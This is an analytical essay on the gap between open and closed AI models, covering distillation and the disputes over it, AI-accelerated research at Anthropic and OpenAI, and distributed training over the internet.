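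OpenAI's rivals had also anticipated the idea. Cloutier and colleagues mention two public clues: an OpenAI paper on rewarding a model for each correct step of its reasoning, and the hiring of Noam Brown, a researcher known for game-playing programs that plan ahead. By the middle of 2024, every major laboratory was publishing research on using more compute while a model answers. Rivals had therefore begun some of the work before the four months started, when there was nothing yet to copy.

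Whether R1 really matched o1 is less clear. *WeirdML*, a benchmark run by Håvard Tveit Ihle, gives models unusual machine-learning problems. In one, the model must write a program that learns to recognise a shape, such as a star, from 512 points, many of which are random noise. The model gets five attempts, sees its accuracy and any error messages after each, and must work within tight limits on time and hardware. Ihle has published six of the tasks and keeps the details of the others private, so developers cannot easily train for them.

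*Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, an analysis from about August 2025, tracks scores on these tasks from GPT-4 onwards. Open models took more than a year to match GPT-4. R1 was the first really capable open reasoning model, but neither it nor its May update reached o1's level. Qwen3, Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5 then roughly matched DeepSeek without surpassing it. Eleven months after o1-preview, no open model had matched it.

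DeepSeek had published its method with R1 in January 2025, so the basic technique was public for most of those eleven months. Other Chinese developers used it and matched o1 in contest mathematics, but not on unfamiliar problems. The method alone was not enough for that, perhaps because their underlying models were weaker, their training tasks were less varied or they had too little compute.

Open models have since moved well past o1. The WeirdML team's later 17-benchmark comparison shows them matching much newer closed models in 2026, even on private tests. The comparison's 4.3-month figure for R1 covers only the score thresholds that R1 crossed. Thresholds that R1 missed counted as longer lags once a later model crossed them. The measured lag for a single breakthrough ranges from about four months to more than eleven, depending on the test. That range is wider than the drop from 8.5 to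 4.8 months that SemiAnalysis found between the last two eras.

### How the knowledge spreads

Even if rivals learn only that a method works, that knowledge is valuable because it can spare them some failed experiments. Once OpenAI showed that a model could improve greatly by reasoning for longer, other companies could commit people and chips to the idea without worrying that it was a dead end. Epoch AI compares this to the four-minute mile, which several runners achieved soon after the first. Epoch AI also reports a rumour that Anthropic reproduced the reasoning method about two weeks after OpenAI announced o1. If the rumour is true, reproducing the method was a small part of the work needed to release a reasoning model, since Anthropic did not release one until February 2025.

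A few published hints can take a follower much further. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from the sequence of its building blocks. Its results at a 2020 competition were far better than anyone else's. Within seven months, a small academic team had built a similar system, RoseTTAFold. According to Epoch AI, the team knew that AlphaFold 2 was a single trained system that compared the sequences of related proteins using attention, the Transformer's central mechanism, and then produced a finished shape. The team did not know the exact architecture, what errors the training penalised or which training techniques DeepMind had used. DeepMind published those details on 15 July 2021, the day RoseTTAFold's paper appeared.

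RoseTTAFold came close to AlphaFold 2's accuracy with roughly half the compute. On a measure of how well predicted shapes fit the real ones, it scored about 80%, compared with about 90% for AlphaFold 2. Training took four weeks on 64 chips, so the team must have spent most of the seven months working out what to train. The case is encouraging for followers, but AlphaFold 2 needed only about 3 × 10^21 FLOP, more than 20,000 times less than Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-5. A university group that worked out how OpenAI had built GPT-5 could not have afforded to replicate it.

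Researchers who change jobs take with them details that papers leave out, including which experiments failed. Epoch AI notes that some have left OpenAI for poorer companies, such as the French developer Mistral AI. Others move to richer companies, and the richest pay the most, so hiring does not clearly favour companies trying to catch up.

### What distillation can copy

Distillation lets a rival gain some of a model's abilities without learning how its developer produced them. In the original technique, a student model learns from the probabilities that a teacher model gives to every possible next token. A closed developer's customers usually see only the model's text, so a rival collects many answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. This still works well when the text includes the reasoning, because the student can imitate each step.

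DeepSeek ran the clearest public test when it used R1 as the teacher for several of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models. It trained them on about 800,000 examples, or some 4 billion tokens, while Alibaba had pretrained the largest Qwen2.5 on 18 trillion tokens. Epoch AI gives the results on AIME, a contest for strong school mathematicians, MATH, a set of mostly easier contest problems, and GPQA Diamond, which contains graduate-level science questions.

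| Model | Parameters used per token | AIME | MATH | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen, 32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen, 14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen, 7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen, 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The smallest student kept 86% of its teacher's score on MATH but only 36% on AIME. It learned very little on GPQA, where guessing among the four options scores 25%. Distillation seems to reduce pretraining compute by a factor of a hundred or more when judged by MATH alone, but the saving is several-fold on GPQA.

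Epoch AI found only rough evidence on broader abilities. Ai2's Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training tokens, but distillation was only one part of Ai2's method. OpenAI's "mini" models probably have several times fewer parameters than the models they were distilled from, and people comparing answers preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time. The small models do worse on questions that require recalling many facts. From this, Epoch AI guesses that distillation shrinks a compute gap severalfold but does not close a tenfold gap.

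A saving of that size could explain why open models are closer to the frontier on Epoch AI's index than expected given their shortage of compute. Tuning for public tests could also explain it. The two are hard to tell apart because a student model trained on a teacher model's answers to test-like questions will do best on questions of that kind.

Distillation does not replace large-scale reinforcement learning. A student model trained on a teacher model's successful attempts sees few of the mistakes it will make. In a long programming task, it may make a mistake that its teacher never made and have no example of how to recover. In reinforcement learning, the model learns to recover by practising on its own attempts, including the bad ones. Epoch AI, drawing on Nathan Lambert, therefore expects followers to need their own practice environments and training runs. A closed model can help with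 these too, by writing tasks or grading attempts, but the follower still pays for the computation.

### Accusations and replies

In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through fraudulent accounts, against its terms of service. OpenAI had warned American lawmakers about DeepSeek earlier that month. The three companies did not immediately respond to requests for comment, according to iTnews' *Chinese AI companies 'distilled' Claude to improve own models, Anthropic says*. ThePrint reported that by September Anthropic was describing attacks from seven laboratories in China and said the largest was connected with Alibaba.

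Anthropic attributed over 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and only about 150,000 to DeepSeek. If an exchange holds about 10,000 tokens, as Lambert has suggested, MiniMax would have gathered around 130 billion tokens and Moonshot 34 billion, many times what DeepSeek used to train the Qwen models. DeepSeek's share would be about 1.5 billion, too little to account for much of its progress, though it may have had other sources. Anthropic also reported that MiniMax switched nearly half its requests to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release, so a follower that is already collecting answers can evidently start using a better model very quickly.

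Moonshot's case became a diplomatic dispute in July, when Michael Kratsios of the White House accused the company of covertly distilling American models, including Claude Fable 5, to make Kimi K3. Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, replied sarcastically that the company must have trained a frontier model in 15 days, since Fable 5 had gone on public sale only two weeks before Kimi K3's launch. Other experts objected that the officials had offered no proof and that nobody holds copyright in a model's output, Shen (2026) reports in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*. The two-week gap makes it very unlikely that most of Kimi K3's abilities came from distilling Fable 5, but Moonshot could still have distilled older Claude models or used Fable 5 in a late round of training.

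China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the American claims in September, according to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), published by the state-run Global Times. The ministry called distillation a neutral technique that developers use everywhere, including at American companies, and promised countermeasures if Washington used the issue to suppress Chinese firms. American developers do learn from Chinese models. *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) cites a report that the American company Thinking Machines used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, among other models, to generate early training data for its Inkling model.

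Reuters found Chinese developers using American models' output throughout a collection of more than 300 papers, patents, company filings and government documents, according to The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*. In one early case, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from o1 and turned them into 10,750 training examples in two languages for a Qwen model. Their paper came out in November 2024, two months after o1-preview. Most of the systems Reuters describes are small and specialised, so they provide little evidence of how Moonshot or Z.ai built their best models.

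The main disagreement is over how much distillation matters. An American official told Reuters that it was the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work said it was one of several factors, along with engineering, data and model design. Both sides have a stake in the answer. Anthropic, which supports export controls on chips, argues that people who see China's progress as evidence against the controls are overlooking distillation.

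ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, might show how a company fares without distilling rivals' models. Its founder, Zhang Yiming, reportedly barred researchers from doing so in 2023 and accepted slower progress as a result, according to Stan (2026), in *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful*. Epoch AI guesses that ByteDance's Doubao Pro gets less out of its training compute than other models do, as one would expect if the company didn't distill. But it makes the same guess about xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4, and one company's internal rule is weak evidence of how much distillation helps.

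### What closed developers do to slow copying

Closed developers have become more secretive about their methods. Google published the Transformer, and DeepMind eventually published AlphaFold 2, but OpenAI released no comparable account of o1. Rivals therefore lack the kind of hints that helped RoseTTAFold's team, but they can still see that the new model works. DeepSeek published its own method four months after o1's release.

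OpenAI also hid o1's full reasoning and gave users a summary. The full reasoning is the most useful part for a rival because it contains the steps as well as the result. In 2026, Anthropic went further by stopping customers from editing conversation records in ways that could expose Claude's reasoning, and by blocking its older models from accessing newer models' reasoning (Zhou, 2026, *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*). It also built a system to detect bulk collection, banned tens of thousands of accounts and began to charge for some malicious requests.

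Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (12 October 2026) estimated that these steps had cut the data distillers harvest by 90 to 99%, but called the evidence early. According to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*, the figure refers to reasoning tokens, and Anthropic says its system wrongly flags fewer than 0.1% of cases. Anthropic can count only the extraction it detects. A distiller who gets less reasoning can still train on final answers, and one with 34 billion tokens could lose 90% and still have nearly as much as DeepSeek used for Qwen.

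Rivals can get around a single company's defences by turning to another developer's model, which is why Anthropic wants other American companies and cloud providers to adopt similar measures. They can also buy records of conversations that other people held through legitimate accounts, a practice Tom's Hardware describes as hard to stop. According to Zhou, the defences also lead to lost sales, disrupt honest customers and require a large amount of engineering work.

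If distillation from Claude had been keeping open models close to the frontier, they should start to fall behind as it becomes harder, but so far they have not. By Raschka's count, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was closer to the closed frontier when it was released in November than Kimi K3 had been in the summer. But Moonshot could have gathered its training data before the defences took effect, or from other companies' models. The releases of early 2027 will be a better test.

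Releasing a model later would delay every form of copying that depends on seeing it. It would also cost the developer months of sales, and there is no clear sign yet that developers are waiting longer. OpenAI waited 218 days after training GPT-4 to release it. Cloutier and colleagues estimate a wait of 114 days for Claude Fable 5, assuming Anthropic finished training the underlying Mythos model in mid-February. Even releasing a model only to selected customers, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview, gives limited protection. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 had strong hacking abilities within months, and Anthropic says Z.ai distilled such skills from leading American models while developing it.

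### Breakthroughs that outputs do not reveal

The easiest skills to copy are those a model shows step by step in its text, such as contest mathematics and planning a program. A few billion tokens of good examples can transfer much of such a skill to a model that already has the necessary knowledge. Skill at very long tasks is harder to copy because the model learning it needs practice of its own, and it is harder still when the tasks come from private work.

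Rivals can learn least from a model's outputs when the breakthrough is a more efficient way to train. Suppose a company found a design that needed a tenth of the usual pretraining compute. Its customers would see a better model or a lower price, but they couldn't work out why from the model's answers. A rival could distil the model's abilities and still be unable to train the next one as efficiently. The Shanghai researchers who trained Qwen on o1's answers warned of this kind of dependence, in which developers who rely on distillation have to wait for someone else's breakthroughs.

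By the earlier formula, such a design would lengthen a follower's lag by up to about ten months while it stayed secret. Distillation would not shorten that delay if it still saved the same factor of compute. It might save less, because a student much smaller than its teacher loses more of the teacher's ability. Epoch AI would be surprised if a model a hundred times smaller than its teacher could keep the same broad range of skills.

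A system that kept learning after its release would be even harder to copy. Steven Byrnes expects the most powerful AI to work roughly this way. A student model could imitate the system's answers, which would reflect what it had learned so far, but would not gain the ability to keep learning. Rivals would have to discover the learning method themselves, as RoseTTAFold's team had to discover how to predict protein structures.

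AlphaFold 2 is a reason to doubt that a lab could keep a breakthrough to itself for years. Academics without access to DeepMind's trained system came close to matching its accuracy within seven months, working from an outline of the design. But DeepMind had supplied that outline itself, when it described its approach at a public competition. If a company told nobody about its new method and used the resulting model only for its own research, rivals would have to learn from rumours and former employees, and would have no outputs to train their own models on.

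## Whether AI that does AI research would make a lead permanent

A company that kept its best model for its own research would give rivals very little to copy, and it could use that model to help build the next one. If the model sped up research, the next one would arrive sooner and help even more, while rivals would still have only older models. In the strongest version of this argument, rivals could never make up a lead of even a few months, because the leader would also be moving fastest. By late 2026, AI was speeding up research at both Anthropic and OpenAI, but it is much less clear by how much, or whether the developers of open models were getting similar help.

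### Why chips matter as well as the model

Two companies with identical models could get different amounts of help from them. Each agent uses chips for as long as it works, so the number of agents a company can run depends on how many chips it can spare from training and serving customers. With ten times as many spare chips, it can run ten times as many agents, or let each one work longer and try more approaches. The forecaster Peter Wildeford, quoted by the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz, guesses that AI companies run their models with something like 10,000 times as much compute as ordinary users.

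OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in October the median OpenAI researcher's agents used $2,400 worth of computing a day at the prices the company charges customers, and the agents of a researcher at the 90th percentile used $23,000 worth. Each researcher's agents did the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour days of work per calendar day, 11 times as much as in May, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación* (2026). At those prices, MiniMax's entire research and development spending in the first half of 2026 would have paid for median use by about 680 researchers, with nothing left for training. OpenAI's own costs are presumably lower than its prices, and a follower could save money by running an open model, but both would still need the chips.

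OpenAI also asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their agents for three months. The median answer was 30% of their team's compute. If that is right, a team without agents would need about 1.4 times as much compute to do as well. A developer with a tenth of a leader's compute therefore has a much bigger handicap than one that matches the leader's compute but lacks agents. But the question was hypothetical, and the agents are improving so quickly that the answer may soon be out of date.

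### How a faster leader changes the gap

Suppose a leader is four months ahead of a follower and both are improving at the same pace. The leader then doubles its pace while the follower's stays the same. If one unit of progress is what either company used to achieve in a month, the leader adds 24 units over the next year and the follower adds 12, so the gap grows from 4 units to 16. The follower has then reached the point the leader passed four months into that year, so it is 8 calendar months behind.

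If the follower's pace of progress also doubles, four months after the leader's, the lag stays at four months throughout. But the gap in capability grows from four months of progress at the old pace to eight, because the leader advances twice as far in the same four months. The frontier on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index has advanced by 14 points a year since September 2024. If that were the old pace, the gap would grow from about 4.7 points to 9.3.

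More generally, let *L* be the original lead in months, *k* the factor by which the pace increases, and *w* the number of months the follower waits for the same increase. Once both have been working at the new pace for long enough,

distance = *L* + (*k* − 1) × *w*

lag = distance / *k*

With a four-month lead and a doubled pace, this gives:

| When the follower gets the same doubling | Distance in old-pace months | Lag in calendar months |
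|---|---|---|
| At the same time as the leader | 4 | 2 |
| 4 months later | 8 | 4 |
| 12 months later | 16 | 8 |
| Never | grows by 1 every month | grows by half a month every month |

A follower that immediately gets the same doubling in speed halves its lag, because it covers the old distance in half the time. The lead grows without limit only if the follower never gets the doubling.

If research speeds up once a company has a sufficiently capable model, it is natural to start by assuming that a follower four months behind will speed up four months later. It may not have enough chips to benefit as much, though. If the follower's pace rises by only half in month 4, its lag reaches 6 months after one year and 9 months after two, and keeps growing. A shortage of chips for running agents could therefore turn a steady lag into a growing one, even if the follower's models were no further behind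 at the start.

The leader's pace might also keep increasing. If it doubled every year and the follower accelerated in the same way four months later, the follower would again stay four months behind. But the distance between them would double every year, from about 3.6 months of progress at the old pace to 7.1 and then 14.3.

### METR's investigation of Anthropic

The best evidence that the leaders have sped up comes from METR, which examined Anthropic's internal data between 12 August and 29 October 2026. Its staff saw test scores for unreleased models, records of training efficiency and spending on agents, and held about 15 interviews. They judged in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not be surprised if the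 true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

Part of this judgement rests on Anthropic's own version of Epoch's index. Since October 2025, the company's scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). These scores include unreleased models, and Mowshowitz points out that someone who looked only at public models could see one jump, at Claude Mythos, and otherwise no change in pace.

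METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. This makes the result more striking, because progress depends partly on compute. If growing compute had supplied half of the earlier progress and kept supplying the same amount, everything else would have had to triple for the total to double. According to Luisa Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build better AI), METR's best guess is that about 80% of the speed-up in October came from Anthropic's use of AI. Other causes probably played a large part when the acceleration began in late 2025.

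Anthropic's staff report much larger effects on their own work. Users of its most capable internal model said they were around 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, twice what staff had reported for Claude Mythos 5 some months earlier, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. These answers came from informal polls and interviews, and METR found them hard to interpret. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* had already questioned an earlier claim of a fourfold gain. It says the claim could straightforwardly mean that AI helps as much as having every technical employee work four hours for each hour that passes, in meetings as well as at the keyboard, and it considers a gain of that kind very unlikely.

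Large gains on some tasks can produce only a small gain overall. If coding takes up half of a researcher's time and becomes instantaneous, she can do at most twice as much of the same work, because the other half takes as long as before. Anthropic reported that its staff were merging eight times as much code per day as before AI. In a July 2026 note, Thomas Kwa of METR offered two possible explanations. Coding might have become at least 23 times faster, with researchers spending much of the time saved on tasks that now hold them up. Or it might have sped up less, and researchers chose to write much more code because the extra code was valuable enough. Kwa argued that, under standard economic assumptions, coding agents had plausibly more than doubled individual researchers' productivity, which is still far less than the eightfold increase in merged code.

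METR also said it might be overestimating the acceleration, because the index favours tasks with answers that a computer can check and Anthropic's progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. Whether that progress was slow matters a great deal for the gap between companies. If, for example, Anthropic had been gaining 8 points a year on a common index while the whole frontier gained 14, doubling its pace would bring it to 16, only slightly faster than the frontier had already been moving. METR might instead be underestimating the acceleration, because some growth rates had recently risen further.

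Outsiders cannot check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, said the details were commercially sensitive and could give others "a roadmap" to go faster. His explanation is slight evidence that the advantage might not last, since Anthropic would have less reason to hide its methods if rivals could not use them to speed up their own research.

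### OpenAI's figures

OpenAI reports mainly on how much work its agents can finish alone. Between March and October 2026, their estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Success varied widely by type of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, 35% of those that involved launching one, and 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that serve models to users.

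An agent's success rate can rise much more than the speed of research. Suppose a researcher gives an agent a three-hour task, spends half an hour checking the result, and does the whole task herself if the agent has failed. At a success rate of 23%, the task takes her 2.8 hours on average, which makes her about 1.07 times as fast as she would be alone. At 46%, it takes her 2.1 hours, which makes her 1.4 times as fast. She would gain more if the agent's failed attempts were partly useful, and less if she missed its mistakes. Work that looks finished can need a lot of human correction, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*.

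OpenAI also warned that part of the improvement may come from changes in which tasks its researchers hand over. If they have learned what agents are good at, the success rate will rise even with the same model. But researchers who trust their agents more may also give them harder work within the same range of hours, which would lower the rate.

OpenAI's measure of results shows a much smaller change than METR found at Anthropic. OpenAI's frontier models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on an internal version of Epoch's index, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). That is 17% faster than Epoch's 14 points a year for the public frontier. The comparison is rough because the two figures cover different periods and use different versions of the index, but they still make it harder to assume that every leading company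 has doubled its pace.

The agents are also contributing more to new ideas, though from a low base. Infobae reports that OpenAI's pretraining researchers credited people with all the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra. For GPT-6.2 Astra, they said they had worked out some ideas in conversation with Codex, and one said his main idea worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers in post-training and safety monitoring still credited people with every idea they named.

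### Whether the lag has grown

If the whole public frontier had moved twice as fast since October 2025 while open developers kept their old pace, a four-month lag would have become eight months by October 2026. At the low and high ends of METR's range, the lag would have become about six and nine months. No widening of that size has appeared on general public indexes. Epoch AI estimated a four-month lag for early 2026, and by Raschka's count Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights in November.

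Open developers also use coding agents and may have sped up as well, but METR and OpenAI measured only closed companies, so the size of any gain is unknown. The extra progress might instead be in models that closed companies have not released, or Anthropic might have been catching up from a slow start while the frontier as a whole accelerated much less. If the frontier had sped up by only the 17% in OpenAI's comparison, a four-month lag would have grown by little more than a month over a year, which would be hard to notice given the variation between individual releases.

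These explanations have different consequences for open models. If open and closed developers are speeding up equally, open models would stay the same amount of time behind, but the capability gap would widen. If closed companies have made progress they haven't released, the public lag could jump when they start selling their new models. If research has sped up only slightly, very little would change.

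### Limits from experiments and judgement

Agents can produce ideas and write code much faster than people, but testing those ideas still requires training models. If compute for experiments does not grow, faster researchers may just spend more time waiting for results. How much this limits research depends on how well more thinking can replace more experiments. In one common economic model, research output is proportional to the square root of labour times experiment compute, so ten times as much labour raises output 3.2 times with no new chips. If every advance instead needs a fixed number of large experiments, extra labour adds nothing once the chips are fully in use.

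Reality is probably between these cases. Agents can find a bug before it ruins a run, or choose a small experiment that answers the same question as a large one. METR saw no evidence that a shortage of compute for experiments would prevent further progress at Anthropic over the next 12 months, but its understanding of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the investigation, and it was not confident in the conclusion. OpenAI wrote in September that compute could become a more important constraint as others eased, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026). OpenAI's number of experiments per researcher reached a record in August, but the company also had more compute by then, so the record doesn't show that agents had overcome the shortage.

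Such a limit would slow the leader but might not help anyone catch up. Followers have fewer chips for experiments, so if they also get better agents, they may reach the limit sooner. The difference in compute would then again account for much of the gap between the two sides.

Judgement may be another limit. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes a test in which leading agents received the main research questions from two unpublished AI papers, along with six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing and model use. The researchers who had written the original papers rejected both papers that the agents produced. The agents had proposed some impressive directions but dropped them after tests on poor or artificial data. They abandoned their most ambitious goals within a day and finished with more than half of their budget for model use unspent.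 Two cases can't establish how agents perform in general, and the reviewers knew that AI had written the papers. Still, the result agrees with what Anthropic's staff told METR, that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people. While that is true, a follower with good researchers can use somewhat weaker agents and still have good ideas.

The futurist Ramez Naam doubts that the feedback is strong enough to sustain itself. In *Where's the “intelligence explosion”?*, written before METR published its findings, he estimated that it would need to be 5 to 10 times stronger. Suppose each improvement in AI speeds up research enough to produce a further improvement *r* times as large. The total improvement is then 1 + *r* + *r*² and so on, which equals 1/(1 − *r*) if *r* is less than 1 and has no limit if *r* is 1. If Naam's estimate is right, *r* is between 0.1 and 0.2, and feedback adds 11 to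 25% to each improvement.

METR's result does not refute Naam, because a company's pace could double once and then stay there. But METR found no strong sign of diminishing returns, and thinks there is a significant risk of further acceleration. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, considers what would happen if the acceleration compounded, with each gain in speed bringing the next one sooner. Naam objects in a later article, *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, that tests with clear right answers exaggerate what agents can do in messy real work. He points out that the length of task OpenAI's agents could complete 80% of the time grew much more slowly between June and October than prominent forecasts implied, though both sides are extrapolating from a few months of data.

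But a lead can become very long even without self-sustaining feedback. In the earlier example, the leader's pace doubles only once, yet the lag grows indefinitely if the follower never gets the same improvement. How soon followers get that improvement therefore matters at least as much as whether the feedback sustains itself.

### Using the leader's own model to catch up

A follower can sometimes buy the improvement. Suppose a company uses each model to help build the next. Once it sells access to the latest one, a rival can use that model to help build its own, without having paid to develop the earlier ones. Unlike distillation, this does not require training on the model's answers. The rival can have the model write training code, find bugs or plan experiments.

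If the leader sold every model as soon as it was ready, a follower with enough chips could get the same doubling almost immediately. The lag would then shrink from four months to two, although the distance would stay the same. The leader could forbid customers to use the model to develop competing ones, but this would be hard to enforce because a rival's request to repair a program that trains a neural network looks much like a university's. A cap on how much any customer can use the model would probably hinder a large rival more, because research on this scale takes many agents.

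A leader could also keep its best model to itself and sell a weaker or more specialized one. It might do this partly to protect its lead and partly because chips that answer customers' questions cannot run research agents at the same time. The more useful the agents become, the more research the leader gives up with each sale. If the leader kept the model to itself, the wait in the formula, *w*, would include the months when only the leader could use it. With a doubled pace, each extra month adds one old-pace month to the distance and half a calendar month to the lag.

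Anthropic already has models that outsiders cannot use. When METR published its findings on 5 November, it knew of three unreleased models that were better than any available to the public. Anthropic had finished training the first of them in July, so it had had a better model than the public for more than three months. If open models were four months behind the best public models, they would be at least seven months behind Anthropic's best. The delay alone does not show that Anthropic has begun to hold models back for longer, since OpenAI waited 218 days to release GPT-4. But if Anthropic's research now moves twice as fast, it makes as much progress in three months of private use as it used to make in six.

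The leading companies pay for their chips largely with revenue from the models they sell. If one of them withheld its best model, customers who wanted the best could move to a competitor that still sold its own. The company could keep that model private for long only if a weaker one earned enough, or if investors would fund research that produced nothing to sell. Competition among Anthropic, OpenAI and Google therefore helps open developers, because each company has a reason to release a strong model if the others might release one.

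Open models can also do some of the research. Lambert, who doubts that self-improvement will make the closed companies' lead unassailable, argues in Interconnects that products such as background agents can run on open models as well as closed ones. A follower that uses its own model needs nobody's permission, and if the model is four months behind, its help should arrive about four months late. The lag in months would then stay steady while the capability gap grew. Lambert wrote in early 2026, before METR's investigation, so he could not consider the reported doubling. The doubling weakens his case only if open developers cannot achieve something similar, and nobody has measured whether they can.

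Theft could end a private lead much more abruptly, since whoever copied the weights could immediately use the model, including for research. Rodriguez reports that Anthropic has promised stronger protection against theft once AI has doubled its rate of progress. The company said in its share-sale prospectus that it might soon reach this threshold, and Cotra thinks it already has. Better security would close off one of the quickest ways for rivals to catch up.

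The leaders might also choose to slow down. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow down so that safety work could catch up, and The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him. Open developers could gain ground if they did not slow down too. A follower that was eight months behind, measured at the old pace of progress, would catch up in eight months if it worked at twice that pace while the leader returned to the old one. It would have to keep up that speed even as it ran out of more advanced models to learn from.

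## Whether open models could be trained on computers with many owners

Open developers who can't afford a large data centre might be able to use other people's computers instead. In distributed open training, universities, small companies and individuals connect their computers over the internet to train a model whose weights anyone can download. The world has enough chips for this, since even the largest single site holds less than 2% of them, according to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025). Yet by the spring of 2026, the best model trained this way was about as good as one that Meta released in 2023. The main technical obstacle is that the computers have to exchange huge amounts of data over slow connections.

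### Why bandwidth is the obstacle

The simplest way to split training across computers is data parallelism. Every computer holds a full copy of the model and works on its own portion of the text. At each step, it calculates a gradient, a list of numbers that show how to adjust each weight, with one number per weight. The computers average their gradients and all make the same adjustment, so the copies stay identical. Every computer must therefore send and receive a number for every weight at each step.

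Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026) describe in *Agora* how chips in the same data-centre machine exchange hundreds of gigabytes a second, while separate machines exchange tens of gigabytes. A typical home connection uploads about 60 megabits a second, or 0.0075 gigabytes. Epoch AI calculated how long the exchanges would take at that speed for a model like DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters. At 32 bits per number, one gradient takes up 21 trillion bits. Each training step involves sending the gradient and receiving the average, a total of 43 trillion bits, which takes about 8 days. DeepSeek-V3's training would need about 235,000 steps, so the exchanges alone would take some 5,000 years.

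The computers can make the figure far smaller by training separately for 500 steps between exchanges and sending 4 bits per number instead of 32.

| Method | Exchanges | Time for each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every step, 32 bits | 235,000 | 8 days | about 5,000 years |
| Every 500 steps, 32 bits | 470 | 8 days | about 10 years |
| Every 500 steps, 4 bits | 470 | 1 day | about 1.3 years |

On a business line of one gigabit a second, the exchanges in the last row would take about a month. These totals leave out the time spent on the training itself and assume that the model learns as well as it would with constant exchange, which is not quite true.

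### Training apart, then averaging

DiLoCo, a method that Google DeepMind researchers introduced in 2023, makes the exchanges rarer. Each participant, which may be one computer or a tightly linked group, starts a round with the same weights, *θ*. It trains on its own data for a set number of steps without contacting the others, and ends with slightly different weights. Only then does it send out how far it has moved. With *M* participants, the average movement is

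*Δ* = (1/*M*) × [(*θ* − *θ*₁) + (*θ* − *θ*₂) + … + (*θ* − *θ*_M)]

In the simplest version, everyone starts the next round from *θ* − *α* × *Δ*, where *α* sets the size of the shared step. If a weight starts at 0.50 and two participants move it to 0.44 and 0.48, *Δ* is 0.04. With *α* at 1, both restart from 0.46. In practice, the shared step also has momentum, so it continues partly in the direction of earlier rounds. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) explains that this greatly improves the model.

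The copies drift apart during a round, and averaging them doesn't fully undo the drift. The DiLoCo paper found only a small loss of quality with rounds of up to 500 steps, but the loss grows with the number of participants. Epoch AI calculates that going from one participant to eight has the same effect as cutting training compute by a factor of 1.5. If each further eightfold increase has the same effect, a network of 10,000 participants would need about six times the compute of a single data centre to produce an equally good model. This estimate extrapolates a long way from a test with eight participants.

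Participants can also send less in each exchange. Quantization stores each number in fewer bits, and sparsification sends only the largest changes. In *Covenant-72B*, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) used an optimizer, SparseLoCo, that does both. It divides the weights into blocks of 4,096 and sends the 64 largest changes in each block. Each change takes 2 bits for its size and 12 for its position, so a block takes 896 bits instead of 131,072, or 146 times less. The participant keeps 95% of whatever it didn't send and adds it to the next round's changes, so a small change that keeps recurring will eventually be sent.

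A later version, Streaming DiLoCo, divides the weights into fragments and exchanges them at different times while training continues. Data then crosses the connection steadily instead of in occasional bursts, and the chips spend less time waiting.

### Splitting the model

All these methods require each participant to hold a full copy of the model, and training a model takes much more memory than running it because the gradients and the optimizer's records have to be stored as well as the weights. Together these commonly take 16 bytes per parameter (Wojdyla 2026, *Expert parallelism at hero scale*). At that rate, a 671-billion-parameter model would fill more than 50 of Nvidia's B200 chips. Few people with that much hardware would have to rely on a home internet connection, so Epoch's example shows the effect of bandwidth rather than a realistic plan.

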